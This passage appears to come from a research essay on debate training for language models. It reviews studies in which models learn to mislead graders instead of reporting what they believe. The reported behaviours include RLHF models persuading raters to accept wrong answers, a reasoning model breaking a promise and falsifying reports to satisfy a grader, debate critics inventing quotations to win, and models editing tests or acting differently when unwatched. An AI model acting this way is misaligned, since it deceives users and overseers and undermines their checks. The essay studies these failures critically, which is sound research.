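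If an opponent reduces the judge's errors from 300 to 50, the judge-tracking debater gives 250 fewer false answers, and its advantage over the belief-reporting debater shrinks from 300 points to 50. That is an improvement, but the judge-tracking debater still has an advantage, and its remaining false answers are the ones the opponent couldn't get the judge to reject.

### Learning to convince

Carro and colleagues studied debaters' own beliefs and found that models told to win often abandoned their own view for the judge's, even without debate training. Early evidence that training can push models the same way comes from ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model to predict people's ratings and then train a language model to score well on it.

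Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used RLHF to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. They paid people to judge the models' work, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Training raised the approval rate by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the set-up, but hardly raised the share of work that was correct. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points.

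The models had learned to cherry-pick evidence from the passage or invent it, and to make consistent arguments for false answers. Their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually check for.

A model can learn a reviewer's habits directly from its reward, as the programming experiment shows. In a pilot study, people typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The trained model wrote programs that were partly wrong but still passed the tests people devised.

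This is good evidence that approval can rise without correctness, but not quite evidence of a judge-tracking policy. Wen and colleagues used small models (about 7 billion parameters) that may often not have known the right answer. A model that can't solve a problem and has learned to sound convincing isn't choosing between what it believes and what people will accept. The people judging the answers also had little time and no opposing debater to help them.

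Wen and colleagues also tried a probe that detects planted bad behaviour almost perfectly in another model, but on these models it did no better than chance. They may have contained no signal of deception because they had only become more persuasive, or the probe may detect only planted bad behaviour.

### Changing what the grader wants

To tell the two policies apart, researchers need to change what the grader accepts and see whether the model's behaviour changes too. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI did something close to this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They studied whether models do what they think a grader rewards when users or developers want something else.

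Højmark and colleagues trained the models on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts so that the models would come to believe what the documents described. The documents never showed an AI system acting on these beliefs, because a model might then have just copied it. They could not just describe the grader's wishes in a prompt, because capable models may recognise this as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated the contrast between the grader's wishes and users' preferences as a test and wrote the code that users were said to prefer.

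The researchers made two copies of each model. One copy learned that OpenAI's automated grader prefers one style of code and that users prefer the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. If each copy writes in the style it thinks the grader prefers, the model is putting the grader's preference ahead of the users'. Each copy has to learn both preferences, because a model that learns only what the grader likes may reasonably assume that users like it too.

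The team first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it usually identified that party. The exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader in three of the four tests.

They then examined four stages of a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of the model sided more strongly with the grader, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, European Union law. The model's preferences changed comparatively little when two of those other parties conflicted.

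Next they tested honesty instead of code style. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, but it can't finish its task without that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned that the grader rewards honesty and that the leadership wants the task done.

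| Version of the model | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version of the model kept its promise nine times in ten when it thought the grader cared about honesty, and about one time in eight when it didn't. In one transcript, it recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, then reasoned that the grader would run tests on the code. It made the promise and broke it. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying regulatory reports.

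Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect on other models. Redwood Research had trained two open-weight models on coding tasks until they learned to pass by editing the tests. When the conflict concerned code style, the pull of the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

Højmark and colleagues caution that the trend comes from a single training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. They add that teaching the models false beliefs may have changed them in other ways, and that the models did not always recall the beliefs when they mattered. The early version broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents, probably because both sets made promise-keeping more prominent. That effect doesn't explain why the gap between the two copies was so much wider late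 in training.

The grader in these documents was automated and scored code, and there was no opponent. The experiment also measured whose wishes a model followed, not whether it said what it believed. The promise comes closest to measuring honesty, since a model that promises something it has already decided not to do is being dishonest. Debate training also rewards whatever the grader approves of, so the result makes it plausible that debaters would learn to follow their judge's preferences, but it doesn't show that they do.

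The same method could test a trained debater. Researchers could teach one copy that the judge trusts official medical guidance and another that the judge distrusts it, then compare their opening answers about a safe dose. If the debater reports its beliefs, both copies would give the same answer. The researchers would have to check that the second copy had not itself come to distrust the guidance. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem when they taught their models about only one party's wishes.

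Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. A debater of the second kind might believe one answer but give the one its judge expects, so that training doesn't change its goals. Their method can't distinguish the two kinds, because both follow the grader as long as there is one. But a model of the second kind has no reason to please graders once they can no longer affect anything it cares about.

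Anthropic did not consider the episode misaligned and saw no wider pattern of self-preservation, though it built a test for whether models protect their goals from training. We can't establish from a single episode what policy a model follows, and since the model appeared to reject the argument, something else may have led it to that answer.

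## What debate training did to answers and to arguments

Early experiments that trained models to win debates assigned each debater an answer to defend. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama model to argue about short stories. In every debate, one debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judge, which could read only the passages the debaters quoted, became 4 percentage points more accurate after the debaters were trained. Its accuracy didn't improve when the team instead trained a lone adviser to persuade it. Because the team decided in advance which debater would be wrong, they couldn't find out whether training to win leads a model to give better answers.

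Newer experiments let one debater choose its own answer. In the most detailed one, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a single model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions.

### One model in two roles

The trained model was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the problems resembled those in a difficult American school competition. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed fixed throughout training. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out test problems. The larger model started slightly below that score but soon passed it.

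Alice reads a problem, reasons in private and writes a solution. Bob reads her solution, reasons in private and writes a critique. The judge sees the solution and the critique, and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice and Bob are the same model with different instructions, and each training step updated the model's weights using the results from both roles. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

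Bob also had a word limit. In early runs without one, his critiques grew much longer and he soon won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Kenton and colleagues therefore penalised critiques of more than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They think debate training will probably teach players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. However, Bob may not be able to explain a subtle error in so few words.

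### Better answers

For comparison, the team trained the same model without a critic, and also with the correct answers as the reward.

| What decided the reward | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between using the judge's approval as the reward and using the correct answers. The gain is only about two points, based on three runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate reached the higher peak, but note that this estimate is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

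More importantly, accuracy without a critic fell after the peak as training continued, while accuracy with a critic stayed near its best level. The researchers could locate the peak because they had the correct answers. A developer who needs debate doesn't have them and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

Answers stayed accurate for longer in training with a critic because the judge stayed reliable for longer. Kenton and colleagues measured the judge by the correlation between its verdicts and the truth, which is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts carry no information. The share of correct verdicts would have been misleading, because a judge that accepts every answer is right 75% of the time if three quarters of Alice's answers are correct, even though its verdicts carry no information. The correlation declined steadily in training without a critic and held up for much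 longer with one.

One problem from the runs without a critic shows what went wrong. A boss puts nine letters, one at a time and in order, on top of a secretary's pile, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. At lunch a colleague learns only that letter 8 has been typed. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. Any subset of the first seven letters may remain untyped. Letter 9 may have been typed already, or it may be typed before, between or after the others. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities, and summing over all possible sets of remaining letters gives 704.

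The model assumed that letter 9 always comes first in the afternoon and answered 2⁷ = 128. It then added remarks in the voices of Bob and the judge, both approving the solution. The real judge repeated the argument and accepted it. Remarks like these appeared in about 90% of the model's solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. During training, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

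With a critic in the game, Alice did not develop these habits, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. A good critique could be short. In one debate, Alice had to find the smallest possible value of an expression. She worked out a lower limit for one quantity and assumed the quantity could reach it. Bob replied that at this limit her equation has only one real solution, while the problem needs three. The judge checked his point and ruled against her.

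This is roughly the result hoped for in the original proposal, and the training also settled down. The researchers played versions of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Alice seemed to improve until about 40% of the way through training and Bob until about 25%, with no clear sign of the cycle between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had worried about. But the run with correct answers showed that the model could have learned to answer more accurately. So either the debaters stopped short of optimal play, or optimal play before this judge doesn't always favour the right answer.

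### Worse arguments

Early in training, Bob often conceded that Alice was right, but by late in training he rarely did. In some of his objections he pointed out steps she had skipped, and in others he quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether its numbers were meant to be real or complex.

The scoring explains why. Bob's reward is the share of the judge's eight votes that go against Alice. When Alice is right, Bob can expect to get nothing if he concedes. A quibble that changes one vote gets him 0.125, and one that changes none leaves him no worse off. Kenton and colleagues found that the quibbles rarely won a majority of votes but occasionally earned a fraction of the reward.

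Alice faces the opposite situation, because a correct answer usually wins most of the votes and a wrong one gives Bob a real error to attack. The same scoring rule therefore rewards the model for accuracy when it answers and for objecting when it criticises. In the 2018 game, both debaters could choose the true answer, but here, once Alice has given it, Bob can win only if the judge makes a mistake.

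Some of Bob's objections were plainly false. In one debate, the problem was to find every *x* for which log₂ *x*, 1 + log₄ *x* and log₈ 4*x* are consecutive terms of a geometric sequence. Alice answered 64 and 1/4, and she ruled out *x* = 1 because the terms would then be 0, 1 and 2/3, which have no common ratio. Bob opened with the words "Alice is wrong" and accused her of contradicting herself when she rejected *x* = 1. The judge went through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

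Things got worse when the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. Bob now relied mainly on bluffing. He routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution or accused her of misreading the question, and he swayed the judge easily. His valid points were almost all about copying errors.

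These inventions look like lies under the definition that Evans and colleagues proposed for AI systems. They were false, they served Bob's interests, and he was rewarded no more for a true accusation than for an equally convincing false one. Calling them lies in the traditional sense would also require evidence that Bob knew they were false. He could have checked them against Alice's solution, but language models sometimes misquote a text by mistake. His private reasoning might help show whether he knew.

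With the weakened judge, accuracy held up better when Alice could reply to Bob's critique, nearly matching the accuracy with the normal judge and no reply. But Alice resorted to capital letters and accusations against Bob in her replies. Kenton and colleagues say that neither Bob's critiques nor Alice's replies were what they had hoped for. The contrast is therefore more between answers and arguments than between Alice and Bob. The same reward improved Alice's solutions but made her defence of them cruder.

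This model's rising accuracy is poor evidence that debate made it honest. A person who gave reliable answers but invented quotations whenever their job was to criticise would not have an honest character, because an honest person would be honest in both jobs. The model's better answers and invented quotations are easier to explain by what training rewarded in each role.

### Instructions that made no difference

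Kenton and colleagues trained Bob with two different sets of instructions, and he became the same quibbling critic both times, though they hadn't asked for one. In their usual instructions, they called him an "Honest Broker" and told him, "Your primary duty is to the truth, not to winning at any cost." He was to confirm that Alice was correct if she was. In another run, they matched the instructions to his reward, telling him to present the strongest evidence against Alice and, if he couldn't find a mistake, to direct the judge to the part that most needed checking.

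The team also told Alice to write a convincing solution with a hidden mistake and a wrong final answer. At first Alice complied, but sometimes jumped to an answer that the working didn't support or revealed the deception with a remark such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." After training, Alice solved the problems despite the instruction, and peak accuracy was about the same as with ordinary instructions.

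When Bob was instructed to mislead, he invented arithmetic errors and bluffed in front of the weakened judge, and training did not correct this. The judge became less reliable, but Alice's accuracy still improved about as much as it did with a normally instructed critic.

| Role | Instruction | What the reward favoured | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering | Give a wrong answer | Usually the right answer | Right answers |
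| Criticising | Confirm correct solutions | Objecting to them | Few concessions |
| Criticising before a weakened judge | Mislead the judge | Any accusation the judge believed | Invented faults |

These results suggest that a model keeps following an instruction to be honest or deceptive only where training rewards doing so. This is encouraging for answers, since an answerer that starts out trying to mislead can be trained to stop. But it also suggests that telling a critic to be honest is not enough to make it honest.

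The misleading Alice's recovery is weaker evidence for debate than it may seem, because she also learned to answer correctly without a critic. The judge's approval alone was enough to discourage wrong answers. But when the judge was weakened and there was no critic, she went on to exploit the judge's errors. The critic prevented this, keeping her accurate after she had stopped following the instruction to mislead.

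The experiment also doesn't show that training can remove a motive to deceive. An instruction in a prompt is easy to ignore, and Kenton and colleagues call theirs a relatively mild stress test. It is unclear from the answers whether Alice had learned to report her beliefs or to predict the judge, since either policy would have led her to abandon most wrong answers.

The "Honest Broker" runs may have had another effect that accuracy does not measure. Each time Bob won votes with a baseless objection, training rewarded the model for breaking its instructions, whereas the critic with the other instructions was doing roughly what the researchers had asked. Although the two critics behaved alike in debates, the first may have learned to disregard instructions to be honest, and the second only to play an adversarial part. Comparing the two models' behavior on unrelated tasks could test this.

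### Paying the critic to be right

Kenton and colleagues tested whether the critic quibbled because it couldn't tell good solutions from bad ones. They froze Alice, trained only Bob and based his reward on the correct answers. In one version, Bob was rewarded for correctly saying whether Alice's solution was right. He learned to do this reasonably well, even on new problems, so the model had the ability to be a useful critic.

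In the other version, Bob earned a reward if the judge reached the right verdict, so he had to defend Alice when she was right and refute her when she was wrong. He improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that its verdicts were too hard to change.

The rewards in the two versions aren't directly comparable, but the difference between them complicates the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Bob could learn what was true and still have trouble getting the judge to accept it. Kenton and colleagues think leading a judge from a flawed solution to the true one is considerably harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots. Their rules may have made it harder still, because the judge had to rule on the final answer, not the reasoning, and a flawed argument can end in a correct answer.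 A judge who accepted Bob's criticism of a step might still have had to solve the problem to know who should win.

The experiment also shows why rewarding critics for the truth is not a general remedy. Doing so requires the correct answers, and a developer who had those could use them to reward Alice directly.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests a milder change to the critic's role, in which the critic decides whether to agree or disagree with the answer and both debaters can win or lose. The researchers did not train the models. In three of five pairings of debaters and judge, adding such a critic made the judge significantly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was hardly better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and the judge tended to summarise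 the critic's claims instead of checking them.

A critic that is allowed to agree with a solution has no built-in reason to attack a correct one. But if developers trained the critic and could reward it only when the judge shared its opinion, it might learn to guess which way the judge was leaning. It would then flatter the judge instead of quibbling, and the flattery may be harder to notice.

### When answers improve and the judge gets worse

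Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment of similar design, in which the answers became more accurate while the critic increasingly exploited the judge. The concurrent experiment used a Qwen model with about 30 billion parameters as both debaters and a weaker Llama model with 8 billion as the judge. On unseen competition problems, debate training produced more accurate answers than training without a critic, but less accurate ones than training on the correct answers.

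The judge rejected a growing share of correct answers. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. When it had two turns, it learned to approve of the solution in the first and denounce it in the second, when the answerer could no longer reply. A judge from the same model family as the debaters showed the same trend, but more slowly.

Answers can improve even while verdicts get worse. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, explains that this is possible because the judge's verdicts only have to favour correct answers on average. Suppose a judge at first accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. After the critic becomes more aggressive, the judge accepts only 30% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. It now rejects far more correct answers, but a correct answer is still six times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong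 one, so training still pushes the answerer towards the truth.

If users will only see the answers, a developer might accept this, but the same weights also produce the critiques. The concurrent experiment measured accuracy using a single random seed, meaning one draw of the chance elements in training. The researchers would have preferred to measure truthfulness or honesty, but found these harder to define precisely and left them for later. Their result supports the premise that training to win can make answers more accurate, but it doesn't test whether the model became honest.

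Kenton and colleagues suggest that the Qwen model had too little left to learn. It could already solve most of the problems and recognise most of the correct solutions. The team had limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens, apparently to make the task harder. Word limits may also explain part of the difference, since Bob took over quickly in the Google experiment, where he had no word limit.

### Whether the critic needs training

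If training turns the critic into a bully, it matters whether that training does any good. Arcadia Alignment studied this question without training any models. It used best-of-*n* selection, which means generating many attempts and choosing the ones that did best with the judge.

For each problem, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions and then 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge estimated the probability that solution *a* was correct after reading critique *c*, written *J*(*a*, *c*). The strongest critic would choose the critique that makes *J* as low as possible, and the best answerer would then choose the solution that keeps this minimum as high as possible:

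max over *a* of min over *c* of *J*(*a*, *c*).

The researchers chose the best of up to 20 solutions and the best of up to 10 critiques, which let them vary the selection pressure on each separately. The 28 problems were programming tasks, visual puzzles and formal proofs.

Without a critic, choosing the programs that the judge liked best lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, with no measurable difference between critiques picked at random and critiques chosen for their effect on the judge. Letting the answerer reply raised accuracy further on the programs and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

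So an ordinary critic that was told to attack and forbidden to concede did as well as one selected to win. If this held for real training, developers could get more accurate answers by training only the answerer, without rewarding any model for misleading a judge.

Some evidence counts against that hope. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues trained Alice against critics that did not learn, and the results were similar to or worse than those with no critic. They conclude that Bob has to learn alongside her. The two findings may be compatible, because choosing among 20 solutions puts much less pressure on a fixed critic than thousands of rounds of training to get past it. Arcadia Alignment likewise suggests that a stronger critic may be needed only once the answerer has begun to exploit the weaker one. Its sample is also too small to rule out a modest benefit.

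Selecting critiques for persuasiveness improved the answers on half of the ten programming problems, mostly because the stronger critiques contained a worked counterexample. One problem asks how many steps a random walker needs on average to visit every point of a star-shaped network with *N* arms of length *M*. The proposed program used the formula *NM*(*NM* + *N* − 1), which gives 6 for two arms of length 1. A weak critique also calculated 6 for this case, so it failed to refute the formula, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique gave the true value as 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

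Arcadia Alignment presents the stronger critique as a successful counterexample, and the formula does fail in this case. But the critique gives the wrong number. The true value is 5, because the walker's first step reaches one end and getting from there to the other end takes four steps on average. The critique still won and led the judge to the right verdict, so someone who looked only at verdicts and answers would have counted this as a success for truth.

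### A protocol that did not take hold

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train one model as the prover (Alice) and another as the estimator (Bob) in the prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. They wanted to know whether training can achieve what the theory describes.

The first experiments used a Llama model of 1 billion parameters for each role, and later ones used versions with 3 and 8 billion. The debates were about multiple-choice questions on long passages. A larger commercial model decided whether the final subclaims were true. The estimator learned directly from those decisions, and the prover learned by reinforcement learning.

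Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend, and its probabilities in a sample debate stayed close to one half. The prover's behaviour barely changed, and its average reward was mostly negative. It often proposed subclaims that had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

The abstract describes agents that settled on strategies exploiting the estimator's weaknesses, but the measurements fit a simpler description, that the prover hardly changed. Guan and Hou interpret their results as a mismatch between the incentives at equilibrium and what training can learn, not as a refutation of the theory. They call this failure structural rather than a matter of scale, but they also list small models, shallow debates and unreliable rewards among the likely causes. They had no test for the kind of hidden flaws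 the protocol is meant to defeat. The experiment illustrates that a reward for honest play has no effect until a model plays well enough to earn it, but it provides little evidence about what a capable model would learn.

### What carries over to new problems

A reward's effect on a model's character depends partly on what the model learns on one problem and applies to others. Kenton and colleagues repeated some of their training with only a fifth of the problems. When correct answers decided the reward, the model did much better on the problems it had trained on than on new ones. When the judge decided the reward and there was no critic, this gap widened much less.

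The researchers infer that learning to convince a judge, and to exploit it, generalises more easily than learning mathematics. They attribute this to the judge making similar mistakes on all sorts of problems, while a mathematical technique may help with only a few. If long arguments impress the judge in geometry, they will also do so in algebra. The researchers say they don't fully understand the pattern, and part of what carries over may be harmless, such as a clear layout that helps the judge follow a correct solution.

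Wang's experiments with small models and school arithmetic support the same conclusion. Across twelve pairings of model and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points, which could have been chance. The judge's approval of the answers to those problems rose in all eleven pairings where Wang recorded it. The judge's reward was at least part of the reason accuracy didn't clearly improve, because the larger of the two models gained 5.4 points when the reward depended on correct answers instead. The smaller model showed no clear gain even then.

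Kenton and colleagues write that models exploit their judges more when the judge is weaker than the model it scores. But in Wang's data, the judge's own ability to tell right answers from wrong ones predicted the extent of exploitation better than the gap between judge and model did. Twelve pairings are too few to separate the two explanations, and only one judge was smaller than its model. If exploitation depends on the judge's ability rather than the gap, better judges would help even as debaters continue to improve.

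Both experiments measured this without a critic, so they don't show how far a trained critic's habits would spread. But Bob learns from the same judge, and a false accusation that works against one solution will often work against another. Kenton and colleagues warn that rewarding exploitation on even a few problems could have a disproportionate effect on how a model behaves elsewhere.

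## Direct answers given without a debate

Most users of a debate-trained system would never see a debate. Irving and colleagues proposed holding debates only in training, because in use "it suffices to stop after step 2", when the system has stated its opening answer. A traveller who asks where to go on holiday sees the answer "Alaska" but no reply from Bob, the opposing debater. Systems that act in the world, such as robots, need one debate per action in training, but once trained they can act as soon as they have chosen what to do.

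Stopping early saves time and computing power, but people then rely on answers no opponent has challenged. Whatever kept Alice accurate in training must therefore keep working when nobody will argue with her.

### Why the opening answer should carry over

Alice is a language model with fixed weights, so her input *x* determines the probability π(*a* | *x*) that she gives answer *a*. She gives her opening answer before Bob has written anything, so the debate can't affect it. If *x* stays the same, so does π(*a* | *x*), whether or not a debate follows. If she gets 75% of a set of questions right when a debate follows, she will get about 75% of them right when none does.

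This argument doesn't require Alice to be honest. If she says there are 25 primes up to 100 only because she expects 25 to win, she will still say 25 even if someone has cancelled the debate without telling her. The argument also applies if she simulates a debate before answering, which Irving and colleagues suggest as a way to strengthen answers once the system is in use.

It does require that the weights stay the same and that Alice treats the inputs the same way. In practice, the questions must resemble those in training, nothing can reveal that her answers are no longer scrutinized, and nobody can change the model after training.

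Training can be relied on to improve a model's answers only on questions similar to those it was trained on. A debater that has learned to solve competition mathematics may be no better than before at advising on drug doses.

It is hard to hide from a model that its answers are no longer being scrutinized, because it can respond to small traces of a grader. In one hand-picked transcript from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked for an odd number, but metadata in the prompt showed that a grader was rewarding even ones. A late version of o3 ignored the user's request in order to satisfy the grader. Højmark and colleagues also suggest that a model may try to satisfy users in ordinary chat but reason about graders on tasks that look like its training.

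How much such a cue matters depends on which policy the debater has learned. In the example of 1,000 questions, the judge was wrong about 50 after a debate and might have been wrong about 300 without one. A belief-reporting debater gives 1,000 true answers with or without a debate. A judge-tracking debater gives 950 as long as it keeps predicting the verdicts a judge would reach after a debate. If it notices that the user will hear no opposing argument and starts predicting what the user will accept, it gives only 700, assuming the user has the same blind spots as the judge. It may also find nobody whose approval it can predict, and Højmark and colleagues point out that nothing then ties its behaviour to what its developers intended.

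Developers also tend to keep training a model before they release it, for example to improve its manner in conversation. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, show how sensitive honest answers can be to the rewards used in such training. In one of their tasks, a model says whether a program is correct. It receives a reward *b* for answering "correct", which nobody checks, and a reward *r* for answering "buggy" if it also supplies an input on which the program fails. When the program is buggy, the model can therefore always get *b* by bluffing. If it finds a working input with probability *p*, the honest answer has a higher average reward when *pr* is greater than *b*. One coding model found such an input 73.5% of the time, so with a reward of 1 for bluffing, *r* had to be more than about 1.36 for honesty to have the higher average reward.

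Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule in seven conditions, which also included logic puzzles and school mathematics. The model ended up bluffing nearly all the time in most runs well below the threshold, but in none of the runs where honesty earned more reward than bluffing at the start. In one set of logic puzzles, a simple probe fitted before training could still read the right verdict from a model that had turned to bluffing, so training had changed the model's answers without erasing its information about the truth.

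On harder puzzles, models trained from the start with a reward slightly below the threshold (*pr*/*b* = 0.92) mostly bluffed for a time, and were at most 47% honest after 160 steps. Models that had first trained under a reward for valid proofs stayed at least 67% honest at the same rewards. However, the earlier training had also raised their success rate from 66% to 77%, which brings the ratio to about 1.07. Honesty therefore earned these models more reward on average than bluffing, so the result doesn't show that they would have stayed honest out of habit if bluffing had earned more.

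### What the opening answer leaves out

Conversations rarely end with the first answer. Suppose the traveller replies, "Isn't Alaska freezing in February?" In a debate, Bob raises the objections and Alice has to beat them. When Kenton and colleagues gave Alice a turn to reply, they told her, "Try your hardest to argue against Bob's critique of your solution." Under the 2018 rules, she would also lose if she switched to Hawaii. This kind of training gives her practice at defending Alaska but not at admitting that the traveller has a point. In most of Kenton and colleagues' runs she had no turn to reply, so she learned nothing directly from those debates about handling follow-up questions.

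Without a debate, users lose a protection against dangerous long answers. If someone asks for a 100-page summary of an economic policy, Irving and colleagues propose that the debaters commit to their documents and show the judge only small parts. If one debater's document is dangerous to read or act on, the other can warn the judge while most of it is still hidden. A user who gets the document directly sees all of it without a warning.

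Questions about the system itself, such as "Did you guess that?" and "Would you have answered differently if nobody were checking?", are difficult for another reason. Irving and colleagues remark that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. Similarly, Bob may be a copy of Alice, but he can't show the judge what happened inside her unless the judge has a reliable way to read her activations. The debates therefore give her little reason to answer such questions truthfully, even if they make her very reliable about primes.

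Some questions, such as whether a city should build a tram line, may have no judge who could settle them. Kenton and colleagues expect AI judges to find it much harder on such questions to tell sound reasoning from arguments that are merely persuasive or flattering. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* likewise warns against assuming that its results on code and logic apply to fuzzier subjects. If debate training does affect an AI's advice about trams, it may only make the AI favor whichever side is easier to defend.

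### What the training studies measured

Kenton and colleagues tested their model on new problems from the same collection as the training problems, but they still prompted it for a debate. They told Alice that she had to convince a judge, that an opponent named Bob would look for any error "no matter how subtle", and that her reasoning had to be easy to follow if she wanted to win and earn the reward. The gains in accuracy were therefore in opening answers to a debate, and may or may not extend to answers given to a user who types in only a problem.

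In the experiment with misleading instructions, Alice learned to solve problems correctly even when told to get them wrong. The researchers trained and tested her with the same instruction, so the result shows that rewards can change a model's response to a particular prompt. Prompts may still matter, because the experiment didn't test how a model responds to one it never saw in training.

Kenton and colleagues list only one ordinary prompt for Alice's solutions, and it mentions Bob, the critic. Alice also wrote remarks in Bob's voice in the runs without him, so her prompt probably mentioned him there too. Her accuracy in those runs still declined after its early peak, which hints that telling a model to expect an opponent doesn't keep it accurate if training continues without one.

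No published study appears to have tested a debate-trained model with a plain prompt outside a debate. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues listed three experiments that had trained debaters. One, by Arnesen and colleagues, measured the judge's accuracy, and the other two measured the accuracy of answers given in the debate game.

Researchers could easily run the missing test by giving the trained model the same new problems under the debate prompt, with no instructions, and with a note that nobody will check the answer. They would also have to test a model trained on correct answers, because the debate prompt asks for detailed step-by-step thinking and promises that every problem is solvable. Without that prompt, either model might be less accurate simply because it thinks less. A drop in accuracy only in the debate-trained model would be more worrying. The most useful problems would be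 those on which the judge tends to err, because the belief-reporting and judge-tracking policies give different answers only there.

In the meantime, a developer could keep using the debate prompt, so that Alice always expects Bob. This would keep her input close to what she saw in training. But the developer would be permanently misinforming her, and the approach would work only as long as nothing else in the conversation revealed that Bob was absent.

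### A safety case that keeps the debates

Buhl and colleagues don't assume that the effects of debate training will last once the debates stop. Their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, depends on four claims.

1. Training has brought the system close to a global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. Near any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
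3. In use, continued training keeps the error rate from rising above ε, which is slightly larger than ε′.
4. With an error rate of ε, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The third claim replaces the argument that the same input produces the same answer. Buhl and colleagues expect the system's behaviour to drift as its questions change, so they would keep running debates on every answer and action, and regularly retrain the system with the same reward as before.

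Their plan includes an agent that works in a sealed datacentre and a second copy that answers developers' questions but can't run code. A developer can presumably read an answer before the debate about it, and in that sense the answer is direct. But the debate still follows, so the system gets no cue that scrutiny has ended.

This is very different from stopping after step 2. A developer might save some of the cost by debating a random tenth of the answers, provided the system couldn't tell which ones. The system would still have the same reason to answer each question well, though the developer would take longer to notice a change in its behaviour.

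Buhl and colleagues give a rough formula for how much worse the system could do than one that shared its developers' aims. Up to a constant factor, the loss is at most

ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*,

where ρ is the most damage a single decision can do, *k* is the number of decisions between one round of retraining and the next, and *T* is the total number of decisions. The first term is the cost of adapting to new conditions, and the second is the cost of errors that debate training doesn't remove. If the system makes four times as many decisions, the first term doubles but the second quadruples, so over long use the remaining errors matter most.

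Because ρ multiplies both terms, the formula gives little assurance of safety if one decision can cause a disaster, so Buhl and colleagues restrict the argument to low-stakes work. They also exclude questions that involve value judgements, partly to avoid subjects on which people are systematically biased.

UK AISI posted a version of the safety case on a forum, where readers objected to several of its claims. One reader doubted that developers could ever show that a debater had tried every winning move. A system might know a password that anyone could verify but nobody could guess, and training can't reward it for revealing the password if it never does. The reader argued that, in the worst case, getting an AI to reveal such knowledge is almost as hard as aligning it. One of the paper's authors, replying to another comment, called the fourth claim the weakest part of the argument because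 the system might talk people out of their precautions or interfere with its own retraining.

The safety case is not meant to establish that the system has adopted good values, although a footnote in the forum version could give that impression. UK AISI writes there that the argument "does guarantee robustness to distribution shifts or internalisation of certain values". The word "not" is almost certainly missing after "does", because UK AISI concedes in the same sentence that some outputs will be misaligned, and then suggests that stronger methods might one day make such guarantees possible.

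### One per cent of ten thousand answers

Suppose the system has a 1% error rate in use and answers 10,000 questions, so about 100 of its answers are false. If a false answer would do serious damage on only 200 of the questions, the number of damaging errors depends on why the system gets things wrong.

| Reason for the false answers | Where they fall | False answers to the 200 serious questions |
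|---|---|---|
| The system doesn't know the truth | Scattered at random | About 2 |
| The judge accepts a falsehood | Wherever the judge errs | Anywhere from 0 to 100 |
| The system is trying to do harm | Where they do the most damage | 100 |

The system is 99% accurate in every row, so a developer who measured only its accuracy couldn't tell the three apart.

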